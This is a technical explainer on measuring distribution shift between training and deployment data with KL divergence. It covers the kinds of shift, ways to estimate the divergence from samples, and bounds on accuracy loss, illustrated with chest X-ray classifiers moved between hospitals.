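# Measuring distribution shift with KL divergence, and why the kind of shift can matter more than its size for accuracy

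## What KL divergence measures and the kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data on which people later use it. A standard measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its formula does not include the model, so the divergence alone does not determine how many more mistakes a model will make.

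Hospitals face the problem whenever they install a diagnostic model that another hospital built. Suppose one hospital trains a classifier on equal numbers of chest X-rays from three classes (normal, pneumonia and other disease). A second hospital, with a different scanner and older patients, then installs it. There, 70% of X-rays are normal, 20% show pneumonia and 10% show another disease. The classifier may not work as well at the second hospital, even though it has not changed.

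Radiology models usually do somewhat worse on outside data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies that tested CT and MRI models on both internal and outside data. The median fall in the area under the curve, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was about 0.03. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.10 or more.

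### Accuracy and recall

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The training distribution P gives the probability of each pair (x, y) in the first hospital's collection, and the deployment distribution Q does the same for the second hospital. The classifier f is a fixed rule that assigns one label f(x) to every image. Its accuracy in deployment is the probability, under Q, that f(x) = y. Its recall for a class is the share of that class's examples that it labels correctly. Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by how common each class is:

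accuracy under Q = Σ_y Q(y) × (recall of class y under Q)

So accuracy can change because the recalls change or because the weights do. One model in the review by Suleman and colleagues detects neck fractures on CT scans. On older trauma patients, its recall for fractures (sensitivity) barely changed, from 85% to 86%, while its recall for scans without a fracture (specificity) fell from 94% to 70%. With equal numbers of both kinds of scan, the new recalls would give an accuracy of 78%. If only one patient in ten had a fracture, the same recalls would give 71.6%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists accuracy among the scores that depend on prevalence, which is how common a condition is.

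### The divergence and its direction

For a quantity z with finitely many values, such as the class label, the definition is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_z Q(z) ln( Q(z) / P(z) )

and for a continuous quantity, with densities q and p,

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(z) ln( q(z) / p(z) ) dz

The ratio Q(z)/P(z), a ratio of densities in the continuous case, is how many times as common z is at the second hospital as in the training collection. Its logarithm is positive where z is more common at the second hospital and negative where it is rarer. The sum averages this logarithm over the second hospital's data.

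Take the labels alone. Normal X-rays go from one third to 0.7, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio for pneumonia is 0.6 and for other diseases 0.3, so

KL(70/20/10 ‖ uniform) = 0.7 ln 2.1 + 0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = 0.519 − 0.102 − 0.120 = 0.297

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 would give the same quantity in bits, 0.428 of them.

KL divergence measures how quickly evidence of a change builds up. Suppose someone starts with even odds and has to guess which of the two hospitals a batch of correct labels came from. If it came from the second, a divergence of 0.297 nats means that each label adds 0.297 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right answer. Ten labels add 2.97 on average, which makes the odds typically about 19 to 1. An observer could become certain of a change even if it causes the classifier no extra mistakes.

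Now swap the two distributions. The average runs over the balanced collection instead, and

KL(uniform ‖ 70/20/10) = ⅓ ln(1/2.1) + ⅓ ln(1/0.6) + ⅓ ln(1/0.3) = 0.324

The "other diseases" class, which has the most lopsided ratio, now has a weight of a third instead of a tenth. KL divergence is not a true distance, because it can differ between the two directions and does not obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

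KL can also be infinite. If the first hospital had collected 50% normal X-rays, 50% pneumonia and no other diseases, P would be zero for the third class, and KL(Q‖P) would be infinite however rare that class was at the second hospital. KL(P‖Q) would be only 0.290. If the new scanner prints its maker's logo in a corner that was black in every training image, the divergence is also infinite, though the logo may have no bearing on the diagnosis. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, rule out such cases by assuming that whatever can occur in deployment can also occur in training, a condition called absolute continuity.

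From here on, KL means KL(Q‖P), where Q is the deployment distribution and P is the training distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues chose the same direction because it gives most weight to the regions where most of the deployment data lie.

### Splitting the divergence into parts

The images and the labels can both change, and the chain rule divides the total between them. Any joint probability factors in two ways, as q(x) q(y|x) or as q(y) q(x|y), and the same goes for p. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum,

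ln( q(x,y) / p(x,y) ) = ln( q(x) / p(x) ) + ln( q(y|x) / p(y|x) )

Averaging both sides under Q gives the first line below, and the other factorisation gives the second:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x)

KL(x, y) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

KL(y|x) compares the two hospitals' label probabilities for a given image, averaged over the second hospital's images. KL(x|y) compares their distributions of images within a given class, averaged over the second hospital's classes. No term is negative, so none can exceed the joint KL on the left. Estimating these terms from real images is a separate problem, because the densities are unknown.

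KL(y), the KL divergence between the label distributions, is 0.297 nats in the example. It does not depend on the scanner's output, so it would be the same whether the new scanner were flawless or produced only static.

### Label, covariate and concept shift

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same. Label shift is also called prior probability shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift.

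| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Joint KL | At the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | class frequencies | the images within each class | KL(y) | pneumonia looks the same but is rarer |
| Covariate shift | the distribution of images | the probability of each label given the image | KL(x) | patients are older, and a given image means what it meant before |
| Concept shift | the probability of a label given the image | nothing in particular | KL(x) + KL(y\|x), with the second term above zero | radiologists call a fainter shadow pneumonia |
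| Input corruption | the images within each class | class frequencies | KL(x\|y) | the scanner adds grain |

These kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose each X-ray resembles its true class 80% of the time and each of the other two classes 10% of the time. Only the class frequencies change, from uniform at the first hospital to 70/20/10 at the second. An X-ray that resembles pneumonia is pneumonia with probability 80% at the first hospital but 67% at the second, because more of the X-rays that resemble pneumonia there are normal. The probability of the label given the image has changed, although "pneumonia" still means the same thing. The first form of the chain rule splits the 0.297 nats into 0.144 for KL(x) and 0.153 for KL(y|x), while the second assigns all of it to KL(y).

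If instead every X-ray showed its class unmistakably, KL(x) would account for the whole 0.297 and KL(y|x) would be zero. The change would then meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out this overlap and removes it by counting a change as covariate shift only if the images within the classes also change. It sets the same condition for concept shift, so the 80%-to-67% case remains label shift.

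How the labels were produced is often a good guide to which factor will stay the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) contrasts two tasks. In one, a biopsy settles whether a patient has melanoma. The disease causes the look of the skin, so melanoma can become rarer without looking any different, and label shift is the first kind of shift to suspect. In the other, radiologists outline a brain tumour by looking at a scan. The image causes the label, so a new group of patients changes the images without changing how radiologists draw.

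*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) makes the general argument that there is no reason to expect a mechanism leading from cause to effect to change merely because some causes have become more common. It adds that under covariate shift, the trained model may need to adapt even though the probability of each label given the input is unchanged, because learning from finite data favours simple rules that fit well where training examples were dense.

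### Why input noise does not fit one category

Suppose the second scanner differs only in that it adds grain to every image. The patients and their diagnoses are the same, so KL(y) is zero and the whole divergence comes from KL(x|y). Covariate shift requires a given image to have the same label probabilities at both hospitals. Noise can break that requirement, because a grainy image could have come from any of several clean ones, and its label probabilities are an average over all of them. Many researchers would still classify this change as covariate shift. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) uses corrupted images to simulate covariate shift, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies scanner differences as covariate shift, and González and colleagues give a damaged sensor as an example of it.

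Suppose a single score replaces the image. Scores are normally distributed within each class, with a mean of −1 for healthy lungs, a mean of +1 for diseased lungs, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. If the two classes are equally common, a score of 0.5 means disease with probability 98%. If the new scanner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, the standard deviation within each class rises to 1, and the same score means disease with probability 73%. The joint KL is 0.81 nats, all of it from the change in scores within the classes, but KL(y|x) is also above zero because the probability of disease at a given score has changed. Covariate shift is a fair description only when the noise leaves the label about as certain as before, as with light grain on an unambiguous X-ray.

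Castro and colleagues avoid the difficulty by adding a third variable, the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. Moving from a 3-tesla research scanner to an ordinary 1.5-tesla one changes the measurement but not the anatomy. They call this acquisition shift and distinguish it from population shift, where the anatomy itself differs. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes much the same idea as a change in the function that turns a hidden state into an image. Below, "input corruption" means noise, blur and similar damage to inputs that keep their labels, whether or not it counts as covariate shift.

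Using a model at a different hospital tends to involve several kinds of shift at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trains models on one public collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, and tests them on another, MIMIC-CXR. It lists differences in scanner, prevalence and population between the two.

### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers define these kinds of shift differently. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift as a change in class frequencies that preserves the probability of the label given the image. The more common definition instead preserves the distribution of images within each class, and as the 80%-to-67% example shows, the two conditions usually cannot both hold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*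 (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) counts the arrival of a new class as concept shift, such as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given a fox. The new class has zero training frequency, so the label KL is already infinite.

Papers also differ in the direction of the divergence, which is easier to miss. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares class imbalance with input noise and computes KL(shifted‖baseline). The shifted data are the training data, and the test set stays balanced, so the paper's figure of 0.296 nats for the 70/20/10 mix is KL(training‖deployment). In the direction adopted here, the figure is 0.324 nats. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) instead uses the mutual information between an example and a variable that records whether the example went into the training set.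 This quantity splits into a covariate part and a concept part by the same chain rule, but it can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even where KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

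## Estimating the divergence from samples

Calculating KL exactly requires the probabilities under P and Q, which nobody knows. The two hospitals have to estimate it from samples, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand X-rays each. Before choosing a method, they have to decide whether to compare the raw images, the features (numbers that an inner layer of a neural network computes from each image), the model's outputs, or the labels.

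### What to compare

Every summary of the data can only lower KL or leave it as it was. If g(x) is any fixed calculation on the image, then

KL(g(x)) ≤ KL(x)

This is the data-processing inequality, and it follows from the chain rule. Since x determines g(x), the pair (x, g(x)) has the same divergence as x alone. The chain rule then gives KL(x) = KL(g(x)) + KL(x|g(x)), and the last term is never negative.

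For example, if the hospitals merge the other two classes and record only "normal" and "abnormal", the label KL falls from 0.297 to 0.280 nats. Replacing correct labels with predicted ones can lower it further. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time in every class and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two. The share of X-rays it labels normal then goes from one third to 59%, instead of 70%, and the KL between its predictions at the two hospitals is only 0.144 nats. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) applies the same inequality inside a network, where the divergence between two classes in the features cannot exceed their divergence in the inputs.

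A large KL on features means that the images have changed, unless it is a sampling accident, but a small KL can miss a real change. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, found both cases using two standard image classifiers. They rescaled each image's features to sum to one, treated the result as a probability distribution over neurons, and computed its KL from the average pattern for a reference group. (This compares one image at a time, so it is not the KL between two populations of images.) The measure clearly separated Turkish street scenes from a reference group of Indian ones, but it almost failed to distinguish standing cats from sleeping cats, although anyone can see the difference in the photographs.

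Ignoring changes that don't affect the features can be useful if the features come from the model under test. The model's predictions depend on the image only through these features, so such changes don't affect the predictions, although they may change the correct labels. If the features come from another network, a change that doesn't affect them could still change the model's predictions.

### Why KL between raw images explodes

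Comparing the images themselves avoids the loss of information, but irrelevant changes, most obviously input noise, can then dominate the estimated divergence.

Suppose each pixel at the first hospital is a clean value plus normally distributed noise of variance t², independent from pixel to pixel. The second scanner adds more noise, of variance s². For a given clean image, each pixel has variance t² at the first hospital and t² + s² at the second. The KL between two normal distributions with the same mean depends only on the ratio of their variances, r = 1 + s²/t², and equals ½(r − 1 − ln r). Independent pixels add up, so for d of them the total is

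(d/2)(r − 1 − ln r)

The formula gives the KL between distributions of clean images paired with their noisy versions. The clean images are unavailable, and leaving them out can only lower the KL, so the formula is an upper bound on the KL between the distributions of noisy images.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 50,176:

| Standard deviation of added noise, relative to existing noise | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
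|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 7,698 |
| 3 | about 168,000 |

The label KL from a balanced three-class collection cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats, even if the second hospital sees only one class. Noise a tenth as strong as the noise already in the images could therefore produce a larger KL divergence than any change in class frequencies.

The bound is exact wherever the clean image never varies, but it is not always tight elsewhere. If 1,000 background pixels are always blank, doubling the noise variance adds 153 nats from those pixels alone. If the originals carry no noise, t is zero and the formula gives infinity. The KL itself is then infinite if the noise reaches a pixel that never varied in training, as with the scanner's logo.

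The same noise nearly disappears if the comparison uses only each image's average brightness, because averaging 50,176 pixels shrinks the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 224. One physical change can produce a KL of thousands of nats or almost zero, so a reported KL means little unless the report also states what it was computed on.

### Histograms and the population stability index

For class labels, or anything else with few possible values, the obvious method is to put the observed frequencies into the KL formula, which gives a plug-in estimate. For a continuous quantity, such as a patient's age, this method requires first dividing the range into bins, often ten that each hold a tenth of the training data.

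Banks have long monitored their credit-scoring models with a histogram measure called the population stability index (PSI). It is the sum of the two KL directions:

PSI = Σ_z ( Q(z) − P(z) ) ln( Q(z) / P(z) ) = KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q)

For the 70/20/10 mix against the balanced one, it is 0.297 + 0.324 = 0.62.

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) quotes the customary rule that a PSI below 0.10 is a small change, one from 0.10 to 0.25 is moderate, and anything higher is significant and requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the top threshold at 0.2. The second hospital's PSI is above both thresholds.

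An alarm also isn't enough to tell why the data changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that counts a customer's recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, though nobody's risk has changed.

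The thresholds have drawn a lot of criticism. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. Those rates depend on the number of bins and the sample sizes, neither of which appears in the rule. Under the theory Ba sets out, with ten bins and two samples of 100 from the same distribution, PSI exceeds 0.338 one time in twenty and 0.25 nearly one time in five. With two samples of 1,000, the one-in-twenty level drops to 0.034, so a PSI of 0.09 would be strong evidence of a change, even though it counts as little change under the rule.

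In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew a batch on each of 30 days from the same census data that served as the reference, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches held 50 records, on 12 days at 150 records, and on fewer than two at 200. Theory explains much of this, because with 50 records and a large reference sample, the average PSI when the distribution has not changed is about 9/50, or 0.18, already close to the threshold.

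Histograms also have problems with sparse and empty bins. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single sparse bin can dominate PSI. For example, a bin that grows from 0.5% to 8% of the data adds 0.075 × ln 16 ≈ 0.21. If a bin is empty in one sample, PSI is infinite. Analysts often avoid this by merging bins or adding a small constant, but the choice of constant affects the result. For a bin with 1% of the deployment data and no training data, a constant of 0.0001 gives a KL contribution of about 0.05, and a constant of 0.00000001 gives 0.14.

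The other weakness is handling many features at once. Ten bins for each of 20 features would make 10²⁰ cells, so people compute a separate PSI for each feature, which misses changes in how features vary together. If the correlation between two standard normal features flips from 0.9 to −0.9, each feature's own distribution stays the same and each PSI is zero, but the joint KL is 8.5 nats.

### How much divergence to expect when nothing has changed

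Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical histograms. Since KL cannot be negative, these chance differences don't cancel out, and the plug-in estimate is too high on average. For r bins and samples of n and m, Ba gives the large-sample result that 2nm/(n + m) times the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is r − 1, so the expected estimate under no change is about

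(r − 1)(n + m) / (2nm)

With ten bins and two samples of 500, the baseline is 9 × 1,000 / 500,000 = 0.018 nats. Even without a shift, the estimate will exceed 0.034 one time in twenty, so an estimate of 0.03 would not be unusual. For the three class labels, the baseline with the same sample sizes is 0.004, so sampling error could hardly account for 0.297.

The baseline is much higher when a small sample is divided into many bins. Ponde and colleagues also compared language-model activations between topics, using 50 bins per neuron and 100 sentences per topic. If the activations filled all 50 bins, the formula would give a baseline of 0.49 nats. The formula is unreliable with only about two sentences per bin (Ba recommends an expected count of at least five), but the baseline is clearly too large to ignore.

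A permutation test finds the baseline without a formula, and it works with any of the estimators below:

1. Compute the estimate T for the two real samples.
2. Pool all 1,000 examples, shuffle them, and deal them into two new groups of 500. Any difference between these groups is due to chance.
3. Compute the estimate again for the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 999.

The average of the shuffled estimates is the no-shift baseline. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if nothing has changed, is

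p = (1 + number of shuffled estimates ≥ T) / (B + 1)

If the estimator involves training a classifier, retraining it 999 times would be slow. Maia Polo and colleagues train the classifier once, on separate data, and shuffle only the test examples.

The shuffling has to keep related samples together. If each patient contributes ten X-rays, all ten should stay in the same group. Shuffling images individually scatters a patient's images across both groups, which makes the shuffled groups too similar and produces false alarms.

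A small p-value is evidence of a change, but not of a large one. With ten bins and a million records in each sample, an estimated divergence above 0.000017 nats is significant at the 5% level, and almost any real population will have changed by more than that. This is why du Pisanie and colleagues doubt that p-values are useful for large samples, though they also find rules of thumb hard to justify. Ba recommends reporting the p-value with the estimated divergence, a confidence interval and each category's contribution. Ba also offers a verbal scale for the divergence, from "negligible" below 0.01 nats to "large" above 0.20, but this is another rule of thumb and isn't linked to a model's errors.

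### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods do without bins. If the deployment images crowd around a point where training images are sparse, then a deployment image there will have close neighbours in its own sample and distant ones in the training sample. With n deployment examples, m training examples and d coordinates, the estimate is

KL ≈ (d/n) Σ_i ln( ν_i / ρ_i ) + ln( m / (n − 1) )

Here ρ_i is the distance from the i-th deployment example to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other deployment examples, and ν_i is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training sample. The factor d is there because the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius.

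Aksoy and colleagues used this kind of estimator on the final outputs of small classifiers. They chose it because it takes little compute and converges to the true KL as the samples grow, though they acknowledge that it is biased in finite samples. They also warn that it may be unreliable when the values come from a finite set. One reason is that exact duplicates make some distances zero.

The bias can be severe in high dimensions. If noise raises the variance of 100 independent coordinates from 1 at the first hospital to 2 at the second, the true KL is 15.3 nats. The deployment examples are then so spread out that they typically lie √400 = 20 from each other but only √300 = 17.3 from training examples. At these distances, with equal and fairly large samples, the estimate is 100 × ln(17.3/20) = −14.4, which is impossible because KL divergence cannot be negative. A large enough sample would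 contain neighbours close enough to correct this, but the sample size required grows exponentially with the dimension.

Other methods have the same difficulty. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) gives an estimator of the density ratio q(x)/p(x) at a given point. The estimator's mean squared error shrinks at the best possible rate, in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where N is the size of the smaller sample, β measures how smooth the ratio is, and d is the number of dimensions. For β = 2, halving this error takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times in ten, and 67 million times in a hundred.

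KL is an average over many points, which can make it easier to estimate than the density ratio at any one of them. Holzmann and Meister construct a bias-corrected estimator of KL whose error shrinks as 1/√N if the ratio is smooth enough. The required smoothness rises with the dimension d, so this doesn't solve the problem of comparing raw images, where d is large.

### A classifier that tells the samples apart

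A popular approach turns the problem into classification. Give every deployment example the label 1 and every training example the label 0, and train a new classifier on part of this pooled data to estimate ζ(x), the probability that x came from deployment. With n deployment and m training examples, the ideal answer is

ζ(x) = n q(x) / ( n q(x) + m p(x) )

and solving for the density ratio gives

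q(x) / p(x) = (m/n) × ζ(x) / (1 − ζ(x))

The density ratio comes from the odds, ζ/(1 − ζ). With equal numbers of training and deployment examples, the ratio equals the odds. A probability ζ of 0.8 then means that the image is four times as common in deployment as in training, and a probability of 0.5 means that it is equally common in both. If there are four times as many training examples as deployment examples, the odds have to be multiplied by 4, so a probability of 0.5 means a ratio of 4.

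The KL estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio over deployment examples that were not used to train the classifier. Training examples can inflate the estimate, because a flexible classifier can memorise them and assign them very high odds even if the two hospitals' data have the same distribution.

This method works on images, text and tables, since it needs only a classifier suited to the data, but it can miss a change the classifier is too weak to detect. Singh's comparison included a detector that used logistic regression to separate new records from old ones. When Singh shifted the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years, this detector raised an alarm on at most 46% of the affected days, while a simple test on individual features reached 90%.

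Large shifts cause the opposite problem, in which telling the samples apart is too easy. If every grainy image is recognisable as grainy, the classifier makes no mistakes, and the data give almost no guidance on whether the odds should be a thousand to one or 10³⁰⁰ to one. KL depends on exactly that. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, refers to this problem by an established name, the density chasm. One remedy is to build intermediate distributions, for example images with a little grain, then more, and train a classifier for each step. The logarithms of the ratios add up:

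ln( q/p ) = ln( q/b ) + ln( b/p )

where b is the density of an intermediate distribution. Each step is then hard enough to be informative, provided that someone can produce suitable intermediate data.

### Explicit density models

Another option is to model each density separately and subtract. A normalizing flow is a neural network that maps an image x to a point f(x) with the same number of coordinates, in a way that one can reverse exactly. Training makes the mapped points look like draws from a standard normal distribution, whose density φ is easy to compute. The density of the original image is then

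ln p(x) = ln φ( f(x) ) + ln | det J(x) |

where the last term, from the matrix J of derivatives of f, accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes space around x. With one flow for each hospital, the KL estimate is the average of ln q̂(x) − ln p̂(x) over fresh deployment images, where the hats mark the fitted densities.

Its error has a simple form. On average, the estimate equals

KL(Q‖P̂) − KL(Q‖Q̂)

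The divergence can be estimated by fitting one normalizing flow to the training data and another to the deployment data, then averaging the difference between their log-densities over deployment images. A poor fit to the deployment data lowers the estimate. A poor fit to the training data can raise or lower it, and the deployment images may lie where the training flow had little data to learn from. An image's log-density can be many thousands of nats, so a small relative error in either flow's log-density can be larger than the difference between the two.

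Modelling both densities may also be more work than the problem requires. Holzmann and Meister prove that, assuming only that the ratio is smooth, it is possible to estimate it even in cases where no method can reliably estimate the two densities. Intuitively, X-rays from both hospitals share intricate structure, such as ribs and blood vessels, which cancels in the ratio.

Flows are more attractive when you already have one for one of the distributions. Liu's method uses that flow and needs only samples from the other distribution. It estimates the density ratio and a displacement field, which is a rule for moving points so that the first distribution resembles the second.

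### Variational lower bounds and their ceiling

The Donsker–Varadhan formula expresses KL as the solution to a maximisation problem:

KL(Q‖P) = max over T of { E_Q[T(x)] − ln E_P[e^T(x)] }

T is any function that assigns a number to each image, and E_Q and E_P are averages under the two distributions. The value never exceeds the KL divergence, and it is highest when T is ln(q/p) plus any constant. In practice T is usually a neural network trained to maximize this value. If T is the log-ratio from a classifier, the first term is the classifier estimate from above. True density ratios average to 1 under P, and the second term corrects the estimate when the fitted ratios don't average to 1 on the training data.

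With samples in place of the true averages, the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Banzato, Drton and colleagues (2025), in *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators*, give an example that shows how badly it can fail. They study KLIEP, a standard procedure that models the log-ratio as a weighted sum of chosen statistics, and whose fitting criterion is this same expression with the sign reversed. Suppose there are four training values, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and T(x) = ax, with a free to vary. The estimate then depends on the deployment sample only through its mean:

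| Mean of deployment sample | Largest value of the sample formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | approaches ln 4 = 1.39 |
| 3 | infinite |

When the deployment mean lies beyond the largest training value, raising a increases the estimate without limit. With several statistics, the condition for a solution is that the deployment mean lies strictly inside the smallest convex region containing the training points. Banzato and colleagues note that in high dimensions the mean will probably lie outside this region. Penalising large weights helps only if the penalty is strong enough.

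Evaluating T on fresh data prevents this runaway fitting. Liu does this but cautions that the result is still not a guaranteed lower bound, because the average of e^T can depend on rare training examples where e^T is huge, and a finite sample may contain none of them.

No cleverer choice of method can fully solve this. Suppose the training sample has N examples, and consider a slightly different training distribution,

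P* = (1 − 1/N) P + (1/N) Q

which replaces a fraction 1/N of P with deployment data. About 37% of the time, N draws from P* include nothing from the Q part, and the sample looks exactly like one from P. But P* gives every event at least 1/N of its probability under Q, so KL(Q‖P*) is at most ln N. If a procedure regularly certified a KL above ln N when the training distribution was P, it would certify a false value at least 37% as often when the distribution was P*. A lower bound that is valid with high confidence for all distributions therefore can't go much beyond the logarithm of the sample size.

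That is 6.2 nats for 500 training images and 13.8 for a million. The 7,698 nats in the noise example are far too large to estimate this way. The pixel formula gives that figure only because it assumes that the noise is normal and independent between pixels.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies an estimator with a related ceiling. It applies when the density ratio can be computed up to a constant factor, as with some generative models. One draws N examples from P, weights each by q(x)/p(x), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The estimate is ln N minus the entropy of the weights, so it ranges from zero, when all weights are equal, to ln N, when one example has all the weight. Phan and colleagues prove that the average estimate exceeds the true KL by less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any sample size, and their numerical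 search suggests that the worst case is nearer 0.15. When the average estimate is far from the true KL, it is therefore too low.

### Other distances

Because KL is so hard to estimate and so easily infinite, many researchers measure shift in other ways. Four alternatives are common:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(Q‖M) + ½ KL(P‖M), where M is an equal mixture of P and Q |
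| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | the square root of: average similarity of two examples from Q, plus the same for P, minus twice the average similarity of one example from each |
| Fréchet distance | the square root of ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² + tr( Σ_Q + Σ_P − 2(Σ_Q Σ_P)^½ ), where μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices of the features |
| Wasserstein distance | the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q |

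The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the 70/20/10 mix and the balanced one is 0.075 nats. It never exceeds ln 2, even if the distributions don't overlap, and Ba recommends it when some categories are rare because it stays finite when bins are empty. But once two distributions barely overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes the divergence.

MMD uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are, and needs no densities. Its results depend heavily on the choice of kernel. In Singh's comparison, MMD with a default kernel rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly all shifts in age.

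The Fréchet distance is quick to compute on features, but it depends only on their means and covariances. Two feature distributions with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, even if their shapes differ.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far the data have moved. Adding noise of standard deviation s to d pixels moves an image by about s√d, so the distance stays finite even if the originals have no noise. A new logo in one corner moves an image only by the change in those few pixels. But pixel distance is a poor guide to medical meaning, since shifting an X-ray slightly sideways can produce a larger distance than erasing a small tumour.

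## How much accuracy loss a given divergence permits

The two hospitals have a label KL of 0.297 nats. How many extra mistakes could a divergence of that size cause? Let E be the error region, the set of all pairs (x, y) that the classifier gets wrong. Its probability is the error rate, which is P(E) on fresh data from the first hospital and Q(E) at the second. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so

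accuracy under P − accuracy under Q = Q(E) − P(E)

The classifier is fixed, so E stays the same. Accuracy falls by the net probability mass that the shift moves into E. If the shift only moves mass among examples that the classifier gets right, accuracy does not change, however large the shift is.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, who built a detector of harmful shifts for tabular data, write the same identity with the density ratio r(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y):

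accuracy under P − accuracy under Q = E_P[ (r − 1) × 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

The last factor is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. An error that becomes more common (r above 1) lowers accuracy, and one that becomes rarer raises it. Nguyen and colleagues draw two shifts of equal size for the same classifier. One moves data into the error region and lowers accuracy, while the other moves data out, so accuracy holds or improves. The second case also occurred in their test on census records, where the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points. They explain that women in these data have high incomes less often, so "low income" is more often the right answer.

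### Total variation

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A model error is one such event, so the model's accuracy under P and its accuracy under Q can differ by at most TV.

When the class frequencies change from one third each to 70/20/10, TV is 0.367, which is the increase in the share of normal X-rays from 33.3% to 70%. If nothing else changes, accuracy can therefore move by at most 36.7 points. A classifier that got every normal X-ray wrong and every other X-ray right would lose the full 36.7 points, falling from 66.7% to 30%.

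Nguyen and colleagues cap the accuracy loss at twice the total variation distance (TV), but the factor of two is unnecessary. It comes from counting both the probability that the shift adds to some inputs and the probability that it removes from others. Each amount equals TV, and the error region can gain at most the first, so accuracy can fall by at most TV.

TV can still limit how much accuracy changes when KL is infinite. If the new scanner prints its maker's logo on 1% of images and changes nothing else, KL is infinite, but TV is 0.01, so accuracy can change by at most one percentage point.

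A related bound applies when class frequencies stay the same. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) shows that the change in accuracy is then at most

Σ_y P(y) × (TV between the old and new features of class y)

for any fixed classifier that works from those features. Its example of a shift that reaches the cap is drastic. Two equally common classes swap features, and an error rate of δ becomes 1 − δ.

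### From KL to a cap on the loss

Pinsker's inequality connects TV to KL:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The change in accuracy is therefore at most √(KL/2). For 0.297 nats this is 0.385, slightly above the true TV of 0.367. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 1, so it no longer limits the change in accuracy.

A sharper cap uses the classifier's old accuracy. Replace each labelled example with a single yes or no: did the classifier get it right? This is a fixed calculation on (x, y), so the data-processing inequality applies, and the KL between the yes/no answers cannot exceed the KL between the full distributions. If the old accuracy is a and the new one is a′, then

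kl(a′‖a) = a′ ln( a′/a ) + (1 − a′) ln( (1 − a′)/(1 − a) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

Lowercase kl denotes the KL divergence between two yes/no variables. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) describes a version of the bound for averages of random variables, so the same cap holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label.

When the shift is small, the inequality is close to

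|a′ − a| ≤ √( 2 × KL × a(1 − a) )

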